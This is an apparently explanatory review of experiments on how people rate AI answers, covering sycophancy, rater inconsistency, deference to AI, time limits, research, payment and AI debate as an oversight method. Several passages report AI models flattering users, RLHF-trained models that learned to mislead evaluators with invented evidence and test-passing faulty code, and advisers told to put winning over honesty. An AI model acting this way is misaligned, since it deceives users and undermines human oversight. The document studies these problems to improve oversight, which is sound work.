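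More recent experiments avoid this ambiguity because the person judging the chatbot is also the one it agrees or disagrees with. Rathje, who led the experiments on paying people for accuracy, ran three such experiments with new colleagues, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had short conversations with GPT-4o, mostly about gun control. The researchers instructed one version to affirm the participant's view and another to question it and open the participant up to other perspectives. A third version had no special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The later experiments covered abortion, immigration and universal health care, and used newer models.

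*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. In all three, people preferred the agreeing chatbots to the disagreeing ones and chose to interact with them. They also considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. The researchers had told both kinds to push in a particular direction, but participants mainly noticed this when a chatbot pushed against their own views. This fits the fairness ratings in PARETO. A rater who flags an answer as biased may be right, but she is less likely to flag a bias she shares.

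In the third experiment, the researchers separated chatbots that offered facts from chatbots that only validated or disagreed. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbots because of the validation, but their attitudes became more extreme and more certain because of the one-sided facts. An answer could therefore get a high rating for its tone while its choice of evidence changes the rater's mind.

Naveed and Fain compared how accurate a chatbot was with how much people liked it. They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three sets of instructions or left it as it was. The table shows how three of the four versions performed on standard tests. (The fourth was a milder sycophantic version.)

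| Version | Agreed with views the user stated | Accurate when a user pushed for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Told to put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

They then had 200 people talk with one of the versions about stricter moderation of social media, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, although it had instructions to stay respectful. They also trusted it less than the version with no special instructions.

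However, people did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. As in PARETO, opposing users lowered a chatbot's ratings more than extra agreement raised them. The ordinary version already agreed with users most of the time, so there may have been little room for more agreement to raise its ratings. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed modest differences.

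These results show that a company that asks raters how satisfied or respected they feel may penalize the version that is more accurate on other questions. They don't prove that people prefer false answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on separate test questions, and the policies they asked people to discuss have no correct answer. A participant who found the accuracy-first version unsatisfying may never have heard it correct a factual error.

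The preference extends beyond politics. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 participants. Talking to a sycophantic model made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted and preferred that model. Loyalty to a political group can't easily explain this preference, since the conflicts were personal. People may reward agreement simply because it is pleasant.

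Agreeable chatbots don't always make people more extreme, though. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that conversations with a measurably sycophantic AI left people's decisions less polarized. Whether a rater likes an agreeable answer is therefore a separate question from how that answer affects her beliefs.

### Whether raters have a settled judgment

A rater may not have had much of an opinion of the answer for haste or bias to distort, which would weaken the case for asking her to reconsider. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form preferences on the spot, and they looked for signs of this in two existing datasets.

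In the first, called PRISM, people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had rated, and in 20% of the pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 cases, a person had given identical exchanges different scores, 35 points apart on average. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed fair on one reading and evasive on the other.

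Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of the 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes, where the rater had no real opinion, and 32% as preferences the rater constructed on the spot. All the inconsistent ratings of generic content, such as greetings, counted as non-attitudes, while most of those on value-laden content counted as constructed preferences. The method partly explains this pattern, because the researchers treated the lack of any plausible basis for a preference as a sign of a non-attitude. They also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't show how common either problem is among ratings in general.

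The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's scores for three pairs of requests that had the same meaning but different wording. In 71% of cases, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they differed by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request about dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to the other version. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a reaction to wording. The rater may also have known too little about reactors to realize that both requests describe the same danger, in which case extra time would not help without more information.

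Raters who were more inconsistent than average scored the requests as 13 points less harmful, so the inconsistency wasn't just random noise. Demographics, ideology and psychological traits did not reliably predict which raters would be inconsistent, so a company couldn't easily screen them out when hiring. It would have to repeat some items and see whose scores changed.

In PARETO, participants' positions strongly predicted which answers they approved of, so political ratings can't be entirely arbitrary. Participants stated their positions just before reading the answers, which may have encouraged them to be consistent. A rater can have a firm view on gun control but only a vague idea of whether an answer about it is complete or well argued. When she stops to think, her view on gun control will probably come to mind first, and she may then use it to decide whether the answer is complete and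 well argued.

### Reasons for a choice the rater never made

Companies could ask raters to explain their choices in writing, hoping this would make them think or at least show whether they had. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much such explanations reveal with a choice blindness experiment, in which the experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice for the option they rejected, then asks them to explain why they chose it.

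Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online research platform. Each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset that researchers use to train reward models. After some of the choices, Wu showed participants a new page with only one of the two answers, labeled as the one they had selected as better, and asked them why they had chosen it. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

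Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never did. One participant was given two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed her the other one, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and she praised it as specific and accurate.

The written explanations fell into four groups.

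| What the explanation contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Reasons that fit only the swapped answer | 21% |
| Reasons that fit the answer the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

The second row is the clearest evidence that people can explain a choice they never made. The third row suggests that many participants remembered their reasons for their original choice, even though they didn't object. Some may have noticed the swap and decided not to mention it. In a questionnaire afterward, nine participants described the swaps although they had not objected to any at the time.

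Participants had made their choices before the swap, and those choices may have been sensible, so the experiment doesn't show that 91% of ratings are meaningless. Wu did not select the pairs for being contested. Many were probably close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Language models did most of the sorting of the explanations, although Wu checked the classifications by hand.

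People are more attached to their moral and political opinions, but the problem can still arise. Wu cites earlier experiments in which the experimenters reversed people's stated moral or political positions. People noticed between a third and a half of the reversals, and when they missed one, they could end up defending the opposite of what they had said. In another experiment, the reversals shifted people's voting intentions. Asking raters for reasons might therefore change their judgments as well as record them.

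In Wu's experiment, explanations of swapped choices were about as long as explanations of real choices and took about as much time to write, so a company could not have used length or writing time to tell which raters had thought about their choice. The written reasons that oversight judges give for their verdicts call for the same caution, because a judge may have come up with even a well-written explanation only when asked for one.

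A company would learn more by checking whether a rater's scores are stable over time and even-handed between the two sides.

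## What time, effort and fact-checking do for raters of AI answers

Checking whether scores are stable and even-handed can expose poor ratings, but it doesn't improve them. To improve them, a company might try to get more effort from its raters by giving them more time, letting them look things up, paying them for accuracy or having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on subjects such as contract law, surgery and film trivia, where people have no political side to defend.

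People who judge AI answers can also mistakenly accept an answer because an AI gave it. This mistake, called deference, has no counterpart in most headline experiments and is easy to confuse with motivated reasoning. Suppose a chatbot claims that cloth masks work as well as surgical ones, and a rater who likes cloth masks marks the claim as true. She may be protecting her view, or she may assume that the chatbot knows more than she does. We could find out by showing her a chatbot answer that claims the opposite. If she is deferring, she will accept that one too.

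In signal detection terms, deference lowers a rater's threshold for accepting any claim the AI makes, whichever side the claim favors, so her congruency effect need not change. Her accuracy then depends on the AI's accuracy. A rater who always agrees with an AI that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time, which may be better than she could do alone. Extra effort is worthwhile only if it helps her find some of the 25% of claims that the AI gets wrong.

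### Time limits

A careful comparison takes several minutes even without fact-checking. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed people who read a difficult question, a source document and two long answers, then chose the better answer. The documents were online reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, which the researchers had not picked for being contested. A choice took about 419 seconds, or seven minutes, and only 455 seconds when raters also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons. The extra detail helped train a better model, but the researchers did not test whether it made the raters' choices more accurate.

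Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave raters less time for harder reading. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each person saw the passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it had chosen, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each computer program, and could run it to test it. None of the topics were contested. The models were small and are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

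People judged answers from models before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. RLHF hardly changed how often the models were correct, but it made their wrong answers more convincing.

| Task | Wrong answers that people approved | All judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgments of this task | 41.0% before RLHF, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
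| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programs | 18.3 points higher after RLHF | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

In the first row, people did worse than chance. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run. The three-minute limit might be partly to blame, since it takes time to catch an invented detail in a long passage.

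Raters approved 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after, but the experiment can't show that the time limit caused this rise, because everyone worked under one. To test that, Wen and colleagues would have needed another group to judge the same answers without a limit. If that group's approval of wrong answers had also risen from 41% to 65%, the limit would have made no difference. If it had stayed at 41%, the trained model would have been misleading people only because they were rushed.

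Some evidence suggests that haste was not the whole problem. The reward model in the first row was trained on judgments from an earlier study with no time limit, yet training a model to score well on it still made that model more misleading. But the reward model only approximated the judges, so the trained model may have exploited flaws in the approximation that the judges did not share.

### What time logs can show

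Many companies could study the effect of time without an experiment, by checking whether their slower raters are more accurate. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) has this kind of data on 2,784 people. Each person looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure described as the AI's reading of it, but actually written by the researchers, and the person marked the figure correct or incorrect. Climate change is a contested topic, but the task only required checking a number against a table.

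Time and accuracy seemed unrelated, with a correlation below 0.04. People spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. But when the researchers sorted people into four groups by total time, the slower groups were more accurate. They caught more of the AI's errors, though they also marked more correct figures as wrong.

Both results can be true because the two analyses measure time differently. The correlation uses the exact number of seconds, so a few people who left the page open during a break can hide a pattern among the rest. Sorting people into four groups puts those few in the slowest group, where each counts the same as any other member. The grouped analysis also adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes toward AI, any of which could have obscured the pattern in the simple correlation. Beck and colleagues do not establish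 which of these reasons explains the difference.

The grouped result still doesn't prove that slower people judged better. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, and four of those had a wrong figure, so rejecting every figure would have scored 57% and accepting every figure 43%. A person could gain accuracy just by becoming more suspicious, and the slower groups' overcorrections suggest that they were more suspicious. If the AI had been right on nine tables out of ten, the same suspicion could have lowered their scores.

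People who disliked AI also did better than people who liked it, but again this may be because they rejected more of the AI's figures in a test where most of the figures were wrong. Still, attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than demographics did. This is consistent with deference to the AI being a common cause of error, which political loyalty is very unlikely to have been.

More time also did not make up for a lack of knowledge. People caught 82% of errors involving a wrong digit, but only 31% of those they had to understand the reporting rules to spot, even though every screen showed a summary of the rules.

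Time logs are even harder to interpret when raters are choosing the answer they prefer. Psychologists have found that people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. A rater who decides in five seconds may be careless, or one answer may be obviously better. If the decision takes five minutes, the rater may be checking every claim or may find the two answers equally good.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to use this connection to train reward models. Their method treats a rater's faster choices as stronger preferences, and compares response times only within each rater because some people are faster than others. The method worked in simulations but failed on MultiPref, a collection of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers on general chatbot requests, where response time didn't help the reward model learn how strong a preference was. Kaufmann and colleagues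 suggest this was because the raters also had to fill in reasons and other details, which added time unrelated to their preferences. Agreement among the four people who rated each pair was a much better guide to preference strength, and using it improved the reward model's score on a standard test by 3 percentage points.

If a company threw out fast ratings on contested topics as careless, it would lose many of the clearest judgments. But giving those ratings extra weight as signs of strong preference might favor partisans, who may need only a few seconds to know which answer they like.

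People can also spend extra time on an answer without judging it more accurately. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw an AI's prediction alone or with one of several kinds of explanation. They took much longer to respond when the explanation was extremely persuasive, but they were no more accurate overall. The timer started only once the whole explanation was on the screen. People may have spent some of the extra time rereading it and some thinking about whether to believe it.

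### Questioning the AI

Raters might use their time better if they could question the AI about its answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias*, with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four questions, one on each of contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Few people have strong feelings about any of these, and few knew the answers. Each question had two options, and the AI had picked the right one for three of each person's four questions.

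Participants first gave their own answer and said how likely it was to be right. They then questioned the AI, spending about seven minutes on each question in total, and gave a final answer. The instructions suggested ways to catch the AI out, such as asking for specific facts before a conclusion, or presenting each option separately as a true-or-false question.

Participants' accuracy rose substantially, from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the AI's original answers. The probability they gave to the AI's answer rose from 53% to 81% on average. They moved less toward the AI's answer when it was wrong, so they were not deferring blindly. In 72 conversations, the participant ended up right although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the AI switched to the right option and argued for it. In 40 others, the participant got the AI to contradict itself, pieced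 together the right answer from its replies, or both.

Questioning an AI to catch contradictions works only if it contradicts itself. Recchia and colleagues point out that a more capable model might be consistently wrong or deceive people competently, in which case the same questions would reveal nothing.

Half the participants also read the AI's arguments for both options before they began. They were no more accurate overall than the others, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

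Better reasoners had no clear advantage. Scores on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test were unrelated to accuracy. Numeracy and logical reasoning correlated weakly with accuracy, but neither predicted the results in the fuller analyses. Reflective people were much better, however, at telling true headlines from false ones. This may be because people can often tell that a headline is implausible by thinking about it, but can't work out the rules of evidence or Lojban grammar that way.

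Longer conversations don't necessarily help either. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people did worse on factual questions when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. The successful participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. Harder questions may also have caused both the longer conversations and the lower accuracy.

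### Looking things up

Participants in the first study could learn only from the AI they were checking, but Recchia and colleagues let people search the web in their second study. They hired 106 British freelancers for several weeks and paid each at least $840. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, so they were again uncontested.

Each freelancer worked through 48 questions. For each one, they read the question and its two options and gave each option a probability. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, with reasons, and knew that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time." After adjusting their probabilities, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and avoiding AI tools, and then gave their final probabilities. Half of the freelancers also saw a list of questions that GPT-4 had suggested they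 research.

Each person spent 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions, or 16 hours in total. People without the suggested questions were right 74% of the time, and people with them were right 73% of the time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so copying its answers without doing any research would have produced a slightly higher score.

GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, and people without the suggestions averaged about 35.5. The similar scores don't mean that they copied the AI. If they corrected three of its 12 mistakes, for example, they must also have rejected three or four of its correct answers. Whatever the real numbers were, the research led people to spoil about as many answers as they fixed.

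The suggested questions may have failed because many were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

Research did change how sure people were. Averaged over all the questions, it roughly doubled the odds that people without the suggestions gave to the correct answer. But people also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, when research should on average make them less confident. Suppose a rater is 75% sure of an AI's answer and looks for a source that supports it. She has an 80% chance of finding one if the answer is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, finding a source should raise her confidence to 86%, and not finding one should lower it to 50%. When the answer is wrong, she has a 60% chance of finding nothing, so her confidence should drop to 64% on average.

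Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what one already believes. GPT-4's answers contained several claims each, and people may have become more confident whenever they verified one, even if the conclusion depended on another. In one Lojban question, for example, GPT-4 translated an English sentence part by part. A freelancer could confirm the translation of "cry" in a dictionary without learning whether the whole sentence was grammatical. GPT-4 may also have tended to make mistakes where the easily found sources were misleading, so that even careful research led people to the wrong answer.

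Whichever explanation is right, these people had no stake in how a Lojban sentence should read. They reasonably believed at first that the AI was probably correct, but they tested that belief badly. Confirmation bias can therefore strengthen deference without the group loyalty that Kahan's theory requires.

A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, but two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, the average could easily be off by 8 or 9 points, so we can't tell whether seeing the AI's answer helped or harmed the research.

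Searching online can also mislead people who have no AI to defer to. Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. News is closer than surgery or Lojban to the contested topics that AI raters face. A rater who looks up a false claim about masks may find pages repeating it, because the people most interested in the claim often believe it.

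A company would therefore do better to control what raters search than to let them search the web freely for 20 minutes. For example, it could supply a set of reliable sources, though on contested topics raters may disagree about which sources belong in it.

### Paying for accuracy

Payment made people more accurate and less partisan in the experiments on news headlines. It has had weaker effects on people judging AI answers.

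Beck and colleagues promised half their participants a bonus of 75 pence for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference. In Recchia's first study, half the participants knew they could earn £6, and they did no better than the others. This bonus was a poor test of whether money helps, because it depended on whether an AI that imitated their questioning would become more accurate, rather than on their own accuracy. In the second study, the last 39 freelancers earned an extra $15 for every correct answer, but they too became more confident in wrong AI answers after their research. Their instructions also differed from those of the first 67, so the study doesn't show how the money alone affected them.

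Payment can help only if people could do better by trying. Partisans may already know enough to recognize an unwelcome headline as true, but no payment can help people recall a rule of contract law they never learned.

Payment's clearest effect was on how much people relied on the AI. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. The AI they used nearly always got these details wrong.

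In the second experiment, some people gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results for the 812 participants.

| | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI available, no money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
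| Average confidence | 30 | 38 | 76 | 74 |
| Questions on which they asked the AI, out of 6 | – | – | 5.4 | 4.9 |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI a little less and gave more correct answers. They were still right only about half as often as people who had no AI, and about twice as confident. In the third experiment, reminding people of the stakes before every question led more of them to decline to answer, but they did so only 8% of the time when the AI was available, compared with 41% when it wasn't.

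Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no way of knowing it was wrong. Someone who can't remember a uniform, and who has usually had good answers from chatbots, has some reason to trust this one. Her high confidence would also be reasonable if the AI were as reliable as she thinks. People who judge AI answers for oversight face this same difficulty, because the wrong answers look just like the right ones that led them to trust the AI.

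AI raters' situation is most like the fourth experiment, in which the advice appeared whether people wanted it or not. Without money at stake, people declined to answer only 1% of the time when they saw the advice and 35% when they didn't. A company that adds a "can't tell" button therefore shouldn't expect raters to use it much once an AI's answer is on the screen. The comparison isn't exact, since these participants were answering a question with the AI's help, whereas raters evaluate the AI's answer.

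Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar pattern with puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. They secretly instructed an AI assistant to give right answers on some puzzles and wrong ones on others. In their first experiment, access to the assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 points when they were wrong. They call this "cognitive surrender." A second experiment put people under time pressure, and a third paid them for each correct answer and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Both changes affected how well people did without the AI, but wrong AI answers still made them less accurate in every condition.

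Unlike Recchia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave found that how much people followed the AI depended on their personal traits. People followed it more if they trusted AI, enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on a test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). A capable person can solve these puzzles herself and notice that the AI is wrong, which she can't do with a question about Lojban. On this evidence, hiring better reasoners should reduce deference on questions that raters can work out, but not on those that require prior knowledge.

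### Committing to an answer first

A company could also change what raters see and when they see it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such changes, which they called cognitive forcing. Their interfaces made people decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. The task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals, which is not politically contested. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these interfaces than when the AI simply displayed its advice with an explanation. They liked the most effective interfaces least, and people who enjoy thinking benefited more than others.

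Asking people to think does not guarantee that they will find more errors, and the design of the prompt matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people check AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. People missed errors most often with a prompt called WhatIf and least often with one called Assumptions. That difference was modest, and no other pair of prompts differed reliably.

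In both of Recchia's studies, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and they still ended up more confident in its mistakes. Neither study had a group that skipped this step, so deference might have been even greater without it. But participants' first answers were close to guesses, so they had little reason to stand by them.

Raters could avoid deferring to the AI if they never saw its answer, but they would also lose its help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes two ways of assisting people with 122 questions, 46 of which the AI had answered correctly. Some people saw the AI's two most likely answers. They did much better than unassisted people when the AI was right, but not meaningfully better when it was wrong. Others worked through smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers. They showed fewer signs of overreliance,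 but when the AI was right they were 25 percentage points less accurate than the people who saw its answers.

An independent first answer can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the AI's. Suppose a person researching alone is right 73% of the time and the AI 75%, as in Recchia's second study, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 62% of two-option questions and be right on 89% of those. When they disagree, each is right about half the time. The company could then accept the answers they agree on and send the rest to an expert. In practice, people and AI often make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller. If the person sees the AI's answer before doing the research, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

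An interface can also discourage disagreement by making it more work. Beck and colleagues had some people type in the right figure whenever they rejected an AI's, while others only had to mark it wrong. Those who had to type a correction rejected fewer correct figures but also missed more of the AI's mistakes. Companies that require raters to justify only low scores may get fewer of them for the same reason.

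### When the topic is contested

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions on which people had no prior view. A rater judging an answer about masks may have a prior belief as well as a tendency to defer to the AI. If the AI makes a false claim that fits her belief, both give her a reason to accept it. Deference may also lead her to accept a true claim that she would otherwise reject because it conflicts with her belief, much as readers in Hoq's experiment accepted some of ChatGPT's verdicts against their own side. Training raters to distrust AI could therefore make them better at catching its errors but also more partisan.

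Making raters give their own answer first carries a similar risk. It should reduce deference by getting them to use their own knowledge, but on a contested topic it also gets them to consult their prior beliefs and commit to them. Bago and Rand saw signs of this with unwelcome headlines, so reducing deference this way might strengthen raters' bias toward what they already believe.

Outside research would help only if the rater tests the claim instead of looking for support. The freelancers began by believing the AI and then found reasons to believe it more. A rater who distrusts masks could similarly find reasons to reject a correct answer about them. Twenty minutes of research might then push raters on opposite sides further apart, although each would feel better informed.

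None of these experiments randomly assigned people to spend more or less time thinking about AI answers on a contested topic. Although the debate experiment on COVID-19 claims used a contested topic, it compared arrangements of AI advisers, not short and long deliberation. The best available evidence on the effect of time is still the pair of experiments on climate arguments, but their participants didn't know of any AI they could defer to.

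An experiment to fill this gap would show raters true and false answers favoring each side, and give some raters one minute and others ten. It would also tell half the raters that an expert wrote the answers and half that an AI did, since only deference to AI depends on the supposed author. If raters given ten minutes accepted more AI answers favoring both sides, they would be using the extra time to persuade themselves to trust the AI. If they accepted more answers favoring their own side and fewer favoring the other, regardless of the supposed author, the cause would be their prior beliefs or their loyalties. Asking raters about their beliefs beforehand, as in the climate experiments, would help to separate these two causes.

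## Judges who hear AI arguments for both sides

A rater with extra time or a search engine may still look only for reasons that support her first impression. An opponent arguing against the answer would present reasons she would not have looked for.

In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston published an early test of a similar idea, which they called considering the opposite. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing and reported moving further apart. Asking people to be as objective and unbiased as possible did not help. Other participants had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had favored the other side. These participants did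 not show the bias or move apart.

People examined only the unwelcome evidence closely, so seeing evidence for both sides was not enough. The instruction worked by making them examine the welcome evidence closely too. But people can't find faults they don't know how to recognize. A rater who knows nothing about filtration tests can ask herself whether she would accept a study if it had favored the other kind of mask, and still miss its flaws.

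In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and point out faults in each other's case, and a judge decides which answer is right. Its proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when an opponent is trying to expose them. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked whether people reason well enough to judge such debates, and argued that only experiments on people could settle it. OpenAI's summary of the same title says researchers could start with two human debaters and apply the lessons to AI later. More recent experiments use AI debaters and usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong. Consultancy is closer to ordinary rating, where the rater reads the model's case for its answer and no opponent challenges it.

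### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments on a contested topic. They surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges assessed 121 claims. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, which could cite both reliable web pages and misinformation. The researchers told the advisers that winning mattered more than complete honesty.

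The researchers analyzed 448 sessions of each procedure, which lasted about 11 minutes on average. The table shows how often judges were right before and after.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

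Judges were right 10 points more often after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptics, and the second figure could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about 7 points, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that it helped mainstream judges most. The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and skeptics 5 points more accurate.

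Debate also gave judges a better sense of how confident to be. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence (as a fraction) and the outcome, which counts as 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so judges would have scored better after consultancy by always saying 50%.

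The comparison between debate and consultancy is somewhat unfair to consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful as a group and had several sessions of practice. They began the debates only slightly more accurate than the full group had been, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

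### Whether the judges were biased to begin with

The experiment was meant to test whether debate can correct judges whose beliefs mislead them. But before either procedure, mainstream judges were right about 64% of the time and skeptics, who thought that masks and vaccines don't work, about 61%, so judges' general beliefs hardly predicted their errors.

The choice of claims probably explains this. One claim was that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, and another was that droplets from talking can stay in the air for 8 to 14 minutes. Neither of these obviously favors one side, and nor does the claim about cloth masks. The published results don't sort the claims by which group they favor, so we can't calculate a congruency effect or see whether debate reduced it. The results show that debate helped people with different views judge difficult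 claims about a contested topic, but they don't show that it helped them overcome bias.

Rahman and colleagues see signs of bias in the consultancy sessions. They write that consultants often reinforced a judge's belief when they agreed with her and often met resistance when they disagreed. The table shows the results in each case.

| Judge's first verdict | What the consultant argued for | Sessions | Right afterward |
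|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

The second row looks like persuasion. When judges started with the right answer and faced a consultant who argued against it, they gave it up 51% of the time. They showed some discernment, since they switched more often (75%) when the opposing consultant was right. Still, judges finished with the consultant's answer in 73% of all 448 sessions. The main danger in these sessions was that judges believed the consultant too easily, as in the studies of deference, rather than that they clung to their initial views.

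Mainstream judges were easier to mislead than skeptics. When a wrong consultant opposed their right answer, only 39.5% kept it, compared with 60.9% of skeptics. This accounts for most of the difference between the groups after consultancy. People who trust official science may also be more willing to trust an adviser who cites studies. The groups had only 76 and 64 sessions, with several from each judge, so the difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

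### Debates about unfamiliar science

If contested topics are hard to test because people's beliefs don't predict their errors, researchers can write questions for which beliefs do predict errors. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and molecules that are mirror images of those found in living things. None is politically contested. For each topic, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, along with pairs of specific statements that followed from them.

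Each participant first chose between the general statements. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants held the true belief and half the false one. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The experiments produced 507 human judgments, each from a different person.

One debate concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government banned them, and the false one was that it paid for research and then decided they weren't viable. The debater defending the true statement pointed out that the supersonic airliner Concorde had started carrying passengers in 1976. The other insisted that no such aircraft had really worked: "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard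 of Concorde would have learned about it from this exchange, whereas a single consultant arguing for the false statement would have had every reason not to mention it.

In the main debate condition, 92 people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below 50% because so many held a false general belief. In consultancy, 80 people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

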